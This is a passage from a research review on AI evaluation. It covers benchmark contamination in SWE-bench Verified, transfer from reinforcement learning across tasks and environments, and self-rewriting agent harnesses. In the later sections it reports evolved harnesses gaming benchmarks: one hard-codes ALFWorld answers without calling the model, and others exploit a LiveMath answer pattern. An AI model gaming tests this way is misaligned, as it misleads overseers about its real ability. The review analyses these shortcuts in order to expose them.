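Hardt's main remedy is to give models the same further training before comparing them. This brings benchmarking closer to measuring the ability to learn, though it does not equalise what the models learned before. It is also hard to apply to the leading models, since outsiders can train them further only if the developer allows it. And a buyer cannot learn from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough for a job. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* says the dispute over benchmarks persists because critics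 and defenders want different things from the same number.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified had both leaks and faulty grading. Leaks raise scores and tests that reject correct fixes lower them, so the total can look plausible without showing the size of either effect. The audit that led OpenAI to abandon the benchmark in February 2026 covered 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

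In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests would pass only if the code had a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the report. One task described one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

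Together these make 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Further gains would then depend increasingly on having seen the solutions.

OpenAI found signs that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not specify. The model's reasoning included the information that the project had added this parameter around a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question other models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another, including line numbers, when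 given only the task's ID.

This is convincing evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much the leaks raised scores. The same probe found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from it. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks would not isolate the effect of the leaks, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Measuring that effect would require new bug reports from the same 12 projects, matched to the old ones as carefully as GSM1k was matched to GSM8K. Even then, a project's maintainers might reject a fix that passes the tests.

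### Weaknesses that a new copy repeats

A new test with the same design as an old one will also repeat any flaw in that design. AIME, the school mathematics exam, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that scores on such problems would not predict performance with larger numbers. A model could therefore do equally well on old and new AIME problems without being able to handle harder arithmetic.

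Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review did not measure how many benchmarks were valid. Its standard for evidence was low, since an argument that the design reflected what users wanted could count. It also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

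The problem is greatest when a benchmark is named for a broad ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" to a children's-book museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that because any set of test questions is finite and comes from a particular setting, it cannot represent an unlimited ability. Similarly, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, despite probable contamination, but want a clearer argument before anyone treats its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

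## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

The most direct test of transfer is to train a model on one kind of task, then compare its performance on other kinds with that of an otherwise identical copy that didn't get the training. Since 2025, researchers have run many such experiments, mostly on small open models whose weights they can change. Skills usually transfer well to closely related tasks. Gains on more distant tasks tend to be much smaller, and training sometimes makes a model worse at them.

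### Two ways to train on the same problems

A developer with a set of mathematics problems can use them for supervised fine-tuning or for reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the developer needs only a way to check the result. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a program to compare mathematical answers with the correct ones and to run code against tests, and a small language model to judge whether answers to science questions agreed with a reference. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

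In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that problem and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. Several people told Barber and Denain that they therefore want tasks the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. This kind of training strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, which makes it hard to tell a new skill from an old one that has become more reliable.

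### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had only been pretrained, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and another with supervised fine-tuning on a larger Qwen model's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers.

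| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
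| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |

Both copies became far better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on every other test, though only slightly on some, while the copy trained to imitate written solutions lost much of its ability to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues designed this experiment to check a pattern they had found among more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those models had failed to carry their gains in mathematics over to other subjects, but the gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained on solutions.

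Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it produced itself, and it mostly changed how the model used words that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So". Supervised fine-tuning altered the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task. However, the fine-tuned copy was also imitating a different model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the method from that of unfamiliar text. A third copy, fine-tuned on its own correct solutions, would have helped separate the two.

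Their summary figure makes the transfer look larger than it was. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning on other reasoning tests, the result is 79.6%, mostly because of ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without ACPBench, the published scores give about 15% for reinforcement learning and about zero for supervised fine-tuning. ACPBench scores rose by about the same amount under both methods. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to give its answer in the expected form, and practice at answering almost any kind of question can fix that.

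### Six subjects compared

Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out such gains from formatting. They trained copies of Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what code does without running it) and reading tables. They continued each run until the scores stopped rising. They repeated the experiment with a model of 32 billion weights, which followed instructions better from the start than the 7-billion version, and found much the same pattern.

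Mathematics, programming and science scores rose after training on other subjects, but logic, simulation and table reading scores rose substantially only when the model trained on those subjects. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost anything could bring that knowledge out. Training on other subjects raised scores most on easy mathematics and programming tests, and hardly at all on the hardest tests, including Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles.

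Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when their rewards were random. A rise in a model's mathematics score after training on another subject, such as programming, is therefore weak evidence that what it learned from that subject helped with mathematics.

To look for new skills, Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of many attempts was correct. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one when both had 64 attempts, so training had probably made an existing ability more reliable. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver places people or objects in order using a list of clues, the trained models could solve problems that the untrained ones could not. Training very likely added a skill here, but that training had included zebra puzzles.

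A copy trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as the copies that specialised in it, and sometimes better. This is encouraging for a developer who wants broad coverage, because the skills did not interfere with each other. It is weaker evidence of transfer. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full collection of 92,000 problems solved 39.4% of the zebra puzzles, while three rival models trained mainly on mathematics or science solved 1% or less. But on two tests outside the six subjects, IFEval and the mixed benchmark LiveBench, it scored 35.8% and 18.6%, slightly below the best rival's 39.6% and 19.8%. The 32-billion-parameter version led its rivals on both, by 0.2 points on IFEval and 5.5 on LiveBench.

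Training on harder problems can also make a model narrower. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on difficult mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on problems of all levels, but 9.2 points lower on the HumanEval programming exercises. It also scored 3.5 points higher on one table-reading test and 3.0 points lower on another.

### New types of instruction

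Transfer can fail even within what looks like a single skill. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. It contains only 25 types of instruction, and some models with just 2 billion weights score above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests 58 other types. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

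Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. But they also sought out challenging instructions for IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A model that had never practised either test would probably still score lower on IFBench, so the gap between the two scores reflects both practice and difficulty.

Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, on IFEval's instruction types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so it had learned something that applied to unfamiliar instructions. They had written the 29 new types to practise basic skills such as counting and copying, which IFBench also requires. Adding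 more of IFEval's types to the training helped on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench.

Even the numbers in the training instructions affected performance. In one experiment, models trained on one range of limits, such as 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, did worse than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did about as well as those trained on the exact range, and often better.

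The training lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, from 33.5 to 21.3, although its mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. The reward depended only on whether the model obeyed the checkable instructions. When a request conflicts with an instruction, as when someone asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tend to prioritize the instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for the overall quality of the answer.

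### From one agent environment to thousands

For agents, a new task can also come with new tools and rules. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in all five. These are the changes in score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points:

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four |
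|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it was trained and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. After the model was trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

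The effect of training varied widely between pairs of environments, which the averages don't show. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained agent had pasted the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list. In both cases the agent carried over a habit, which helped or hurt depending on how the next environment worked.

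Forgetting was less of a problem. When an agent trained in WebShop then trained in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. Training in all five environments one after another gave results close to those from training on a mixture of them, although agents sometimes lost more of what they learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks to one environment will not generally prepare an agent for others. Let $V_\pi(E)$ be how well an agent $\pi$ does in environment $E$. Training in a single environment $E_0$ raises $V_\pi(E_0)$, but the developer of a general agent wants to raise

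$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\left[V_\pi(E)\right]$$

which is its average performance over all the environments it might meet, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula makes the two goals distinct, but only experiments can show how much extra environments help. It also offers no guarantee if the agent's later work differs from anything in $p(E)$.

The largest of these experiments is *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and the technology company ByteDance. Its researchers built 1,978 environments by having AI agents collect data from the web and write tools for working with it. As the number of environments used in training grew from zero to about 2,000, the average score across four areas of outside benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained from Qwen3-8B, scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench,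 a test of customer service, up from 26.2%. On MCP-Mark, which includes work in applications such as GitHub and Notion, it scored only 8.9%, up from 2.4%.

This is a much better result than Xi and colleagues found with single environments, but the number of environments may not explain the whole difference. Before reinforcement learning, the model had imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger ByteDance model, which could have taught it to use tools well. The benchmarks also resemble the training, since in both the agent calls tools to read and change stored information. However, the researchers also report gains on tests less like the training, including software repair, with no loss in mathematics.

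Other collections of environments have had more uneven effects. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports average gains of 8.7, 4.3 and 11.6 points on three outside tests of tool use after supervised fine-tuning in its synthetic environments. But *Agent-World* reports that on SWE-bench Verified and a test of command-line work, an EnvScaler model did worse than the Qwen3 model it came from, so the training apparently harmed its ability at other kinds of work.

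The number of environments is a crude measure of their variety and quality. *EnvFactory* (2026) used only 85, with 2,575 tasks, and obtained better results on a test of multi-step tool use than rival methods with far more. Its scores rose as the number of environments grew. The paper reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the second increase was also smaller. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four different kinds with training on 25,000 real contest problems. The more varied synthetic set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set contained. The two sets also came from different sources, so variety may not be the only reason.

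Pretraining complicates many of these comparisons, because a model may already know the facts that a new task requires. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) avoids this by training agents to search for information in an invented world. The agents then did similarly well in a new world that shared no facts with the first, and in another ten times as large. This shows that they had learned how to search and had not just memorised answers, although searching another invented world is very similar to the original task.

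These experiments may underestimate transfer in the leading models, which are far larger. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. In models with 240 million weights, a mixture that improved one benchmark often made related benchmarks worse, while in models with 1 billion weights, related benchmarks tended to improve together. *EnvScaler* also found that strategies smaller models learned through reinforcement learning carried over less well to new environments. However, Xi and colleagues found that models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights had almost the same average gains in new environments, at 3.3 and 3.4 points. The effect of size on transfer is still uncertain, even for small models.

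### What spending on environments implies

The leading companies know how well their own training transfers but publish little about it, so outsiders have tried to infer it from how the models behave and what the companies buy. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". To illustrate this, he compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming, and said companies go even further by collecting every contest problem they can find, generating more and training on them all. He thought this might explain why a model could excel on difficult tests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

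Patel suggested that pretraining might amount to 10,000 hours of practice in many subjects, which developers get without extra work because the practice is already in the text. On that view, a model that seems to generalise may only be drawing on a very wide range of examples. Sutskever agreed that the main strengths of pretraining are that there is so much data and that nobody has to choose it. When Patel asked what the better student had that the models lack, Sutskever called it the "it" factor, a term that does not explain the difference.

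A week later, Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, because people do not rehearse every program they might need. Patel also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who took the effort spent on expert-written examples as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning". Patel has since come to expect much faster progress.

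One objection is that teaching a skill once during training is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but argued that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example was a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answered that nobody could afford to build separate training for each laboratory's slides and then for every other small task in the job.

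Others replied that companies need this training only to build an AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel pointed out that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, so the purchases suggest that companies expect to have to train models in such skills one by one.

When Patel (2026) put the question to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei compared reinforcement learning with early pretraining. Models trained on a narrow collection of text, such as fan fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds. They began to generalise only when developers trained them on text from across the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Amodei thinks the same is happening in reinforcement learning as companies move from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.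 If he is right, companies buy a wide range of environments to get transfer. *Agent-World* gives this some support, at least for tool use. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* offers a simpler explanation, that companies do it because it works.

The purchases alone don't settle whether skills transfer, because they show only that direct training on a task is worth its price. Suppose that training on other subjects raises a model's score on spreadsheet tasks from 10% to 85%, and training in a spreadsheet environment then raises it to 95%. If customers will pay much more for the last 10 points than the environment costs, the company will buy it, even though transfer produced most of the improvement. The company would also buy the environment if transfer had contributed nothing and direct training had produced the entire 85-point gain.

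Environments are cheap enough for this to be realistic. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and an outside estimate puts the cost of the computing used to train on each task at about $2,400. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments over a year, far less than the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The interviewees also seem to expect some transfer. One researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills, and the founder of a company that sells environments said mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

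Patel's argument is more convincing for rare, local tasks such as reading one laboratory's slides, because no company will sell an environment for each of them and models must do them without specific training. Developers could measure this ability by testing each new model in an environment before training on it. If those first scores rose as the collection of training environments grew, with model size and pretraining held fixed, broad training would be transferring to new tasks, whereas flat scores would mean that developers were adding skills one at a time.

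## Whether agents that rewrite themselves for one benchmark improve on others

Researchers have mostly used programming benchmarks to test agents that rewrite their own harnesses. The gains carried over to other benchmarks in some experiments and disappeared in others. People can often see why by reading the agent's edits, whereas nobody can tell what training has taught a model by reading its weights.

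### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts from one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats five steps:

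1. **Pick a parent.** A control program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Find a weakness.** The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Score the child.** The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger sample, up to 200 tasks on SWE-bench.
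5. **Keep it.** The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents helped. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. The control program, which the agents cannot rewrite, picks each parent. When it always picked the highest scorer, the best score on SWE-bench was 39.7% instead of 50.0%.

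Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at rewriting itself. To test this, they had the original agent make all the edits in a run. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents made better edits than the original.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves finer editing tools, which could show part of a file or replace a few words instead of the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. This second change is a form of test-time scaling because it raises the score by using more computation on each task.

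The Polyglot run also shows how selection exaggerates a gain. Scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, or 24 points, on the 50 exercises used for scoring during the run, but by 16.5 points on all 225. Picking the best of many agents on a small sample favours those that got lucky on it.

### Transfer across benchmarks, models and languages

Zhang and colleagues then took the best agent from each run and changed either the benchmark or the model:

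| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
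| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved on Polyglot for 80 rounds. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or nine more tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues count the last two rows as evidence that the improvements do not depend on the model. But the gain was 16.5 points with o3-mini and little more than one point, or about three exercises out of 225, with either Claude model. The original agent scored 14.2% with o3-mini and 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its crude tools may have suited o3-mini particularly badly. Much of the evolution on Polyglot may have gone into fixing that mismatch. The mismatch would also explain why the editing tools developed on SWE-bench helped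 o3-mini so much.

The tests with new models reused the benchmark on which the agent had evolved, so they show whether an edit works with another model but not whether it works on other tasks.

Changing the programming language made less difference. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as an agent evolved on all the languages, and much better than the original agent. A tool for replacing a few lines of text works the same way in C++ as in Python.

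### Learning from more than one failure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit responds to a single attempt at a single task, so an agent can mistake a difficulty peculiar to that task for a general weakness. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of edit based on comparisons. In one, the agent looks for a weakness shared by its attempts at two different tasks. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive.

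A simple model shows why this could help. Suppose that a harness has $L$ components, $d$ of them faulty, and that each task requires $k$ components to work. The chance of solving a task is about

$$P = \left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

In a model where an agent has 100 components, 20 of them faulty, and each task needs five working components, the agent solves 33% of tasks. Repairing ten of the faulty components raises this to 59%. An edit is general in this model if many tasks need the component it repairs. When the agent fails one task, any of the five components that task needs could be responsible. If it fails two tasks for the same reason and they share only two components, only those two could be the cause.

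The theory assumes that these comparisons point to the right components. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations, but they set the advantage of comparing in advance, so the real evidence comes from their experiments with a working agent. They ran the new method and an earlier one, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, from the same starting harness, with the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model and equal numbers of edits and evaluations. Both harnesses evolved on Polyglot, and the researchers then froze them and tested them on two other benchmarks:

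| Benchmark | Original harness | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (used for evolution) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel version gained 42 points on Polyglot and 10 to 13 on the other benchmarks. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to Polyglot or similar tasks, but some apparently carried over to repairing code in large projects.

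### What 60 tasks can show

The percentages on the two new benchmarks correspond to about 60 tasks each. On SWE-bench Pro, the Mendel version solved 16 tasks and the original harness 10. If the two scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference, treating them as independent, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Chance could explain the gains on both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain on Pro is 10 points with a standard error of 7.5, so the 95% margin is about 15 points either way. The gain on Multilingual is 13.3 points, with a margin of about 18.

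Because both harnesses attempted the same tasks, a paired comparison can be more precise. If the new harness solves $a$ tasks that the old one failed, and fails $b$ that the old one solved, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Whether a net gain of six tasks on SWE-bench Pro can be distinguished from chance depends on how many tasks the new harness lost. If it solved six extra tasks and lost none, the margin of error would be about 8 points, and the gain would be larger than chance would explain. If it solved twelve extra and lost six, the margin would be about 14 points, too wide to rule out chance.

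Combining the two benchmarks strengthens the evidence for some transfer, making it reasonable but still thin. The average gain is 11.7 points, which slightly exceeds the margin of error of 11.5 points even without pairing. The earlier method's apparent decline on SWE-bench Pro means little, since it was only from ten tasks to eight.

These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Another run of the same method could find different edits, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat the evolution. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these particular harnesses than about which method is better.

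### Rewriting the harness or trying again

An agent that rewrites its harness attempts the same tasks many times, and it could use that computation for more attempts with the old harness instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Every method was limited to five rounds. The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When test results were available, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Otherwise, the agent had to submit one answer.

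| Use of the budget | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the harness for each task separately | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Repeated attempts did better than a shared evolved harness in both columns. The evolved harness solved only 69.7% of tasks per attempt, so its 79.0% came mostly from having five attempts.

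This comparison puts harness evolution at a slight disadvantage, because a person with a new task often has no tests that can identify the right answer, and a better harness can keep helping after the search for it has ended. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, chose the best version on another ten and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. A set of 34 tasks is too small to rule out a gain of a few points, but a gain like the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points would have been obvious.

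Wang and colleagues suggest that changing the harness can improve Terminal-Bench results only a little. A model with a command line and a short prompt can already do most of the tasks it is capable of, and the remaining failures may come from the model.

The result was very different on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the agent could rewrite its harness while playing, separately for each of the 25 public games. Compared with repeated attempts under a fixed harness, this raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, an increase of about 80% for each model. When the agent could revise only its memory, the scores were 59.3 and 25.9. The rest of the gain came from letting it also write instructions and tools, such as a tool that showed what had changed between two screens. On five long strategy and simulation games from another benchmark,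 EdgeBench, the gains were only 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 9% with GPT-5.4.

A harness rewritten for one game may not help with others, and this experiment did not test whether it would. The experiment did show that the models could write useful tools for a game as they learned it. An agent can therefore have a fairly general ability to adapt its harness even if each adapted harness is narrow.

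### Splitting a gain into its sources

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to estimate how much of a gain comes from overfitting and how much from extra computation. Let $S(H_0)$ be the score of the original harness and $S(\hat H)$ that of the evolved one. The method requires two more scores. $S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$ is the score of the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example through repeated attempts. $S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})$ is the score of the evolved harness after the researchers disable any shortcuts that work only because of how the benchmark was built. The gain then divides into

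$$
\begin{aligned}
T &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0) && \text{(test-time scaling)}\\
O &= S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) && \text{(overfitting)}\\
G &= S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) && \text{(remainder)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose evolution raises a harness's score from 40% to 70%. The original harness reaches 46% with the same amount of computation, and the evolved one drops to 55% without its shortcuts. Test-time scaling then accounts for 6 of the 30 points gained and overfitting for 15. The other 9 are the most that could be general improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews its findings, so the split depends on their judgement of what counts as a shortcut.

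Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of it on average and test-time scaling for 14%. Grouping their results by benchmark shows how much these averages depend on the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
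| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing varied ideas) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote an ALFWorld harness for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the new harness never called the model. It chose every action using a table of where 47 kinds of object are likely to be and fixed recipes for each kind of task, such as taking food to the microwave to heat it. The code grew from 66 lines to 503, and the success rate on the games used for evolution rose from 0% to 100%.

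This harness also succeeded in 93.3% of held-out games, including kinds of task absent from the games used to evolve it. Ding and colleagues think Claude Opus 4.8 already knew the benchmark and wrote that knowledge into the code. The harness matches fixed phrases, so it would probably fail if someone reworded the instructions. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark could not reveal this weakness.

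LiveMath had a simpler shortcut. In 21 of the 35 questions used for evolution, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and the option saying this was always the right answer. All three evolution methods found this pattern and wrote it into the harness, as code, a skill document or a prompt. The pattern also holds in the held-out questions, where one harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 that had such an option but only 22 of the other 71.

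On SWE-bench, many of the edits were more widely useful. One warned the model when a command meant to edit a file had changed nothing. But the same harness warned against large fixes, because most successful fixes in the tasks used for evolution were small. Disabling the warning against large fixes removed 23% of the gain.

A large remainder did not guarantee transfer either. Two SWE-bench harnesses had a remainder of 100% but did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks. They had gained only four and six tasks out of 48 during evolution. If an agent was chosen partly because it got lucky on those tasks, disabling shortcuts in its code would not remove the lucky gains, so they count towards the remainder. Choosing the harness on separate validation tasks, a common safeguard, raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in 6.

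### Lessons from failed attempts

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the lessons agents draw from experience. The agents worked through tasks that the same model had failed three times, and could learn only from attempts that failed again. They received no scores or explanations of what had gone wrong. The study covered ten models, four environments and three methods, which stored the lessons as memories, skill documents or changes to the harness.

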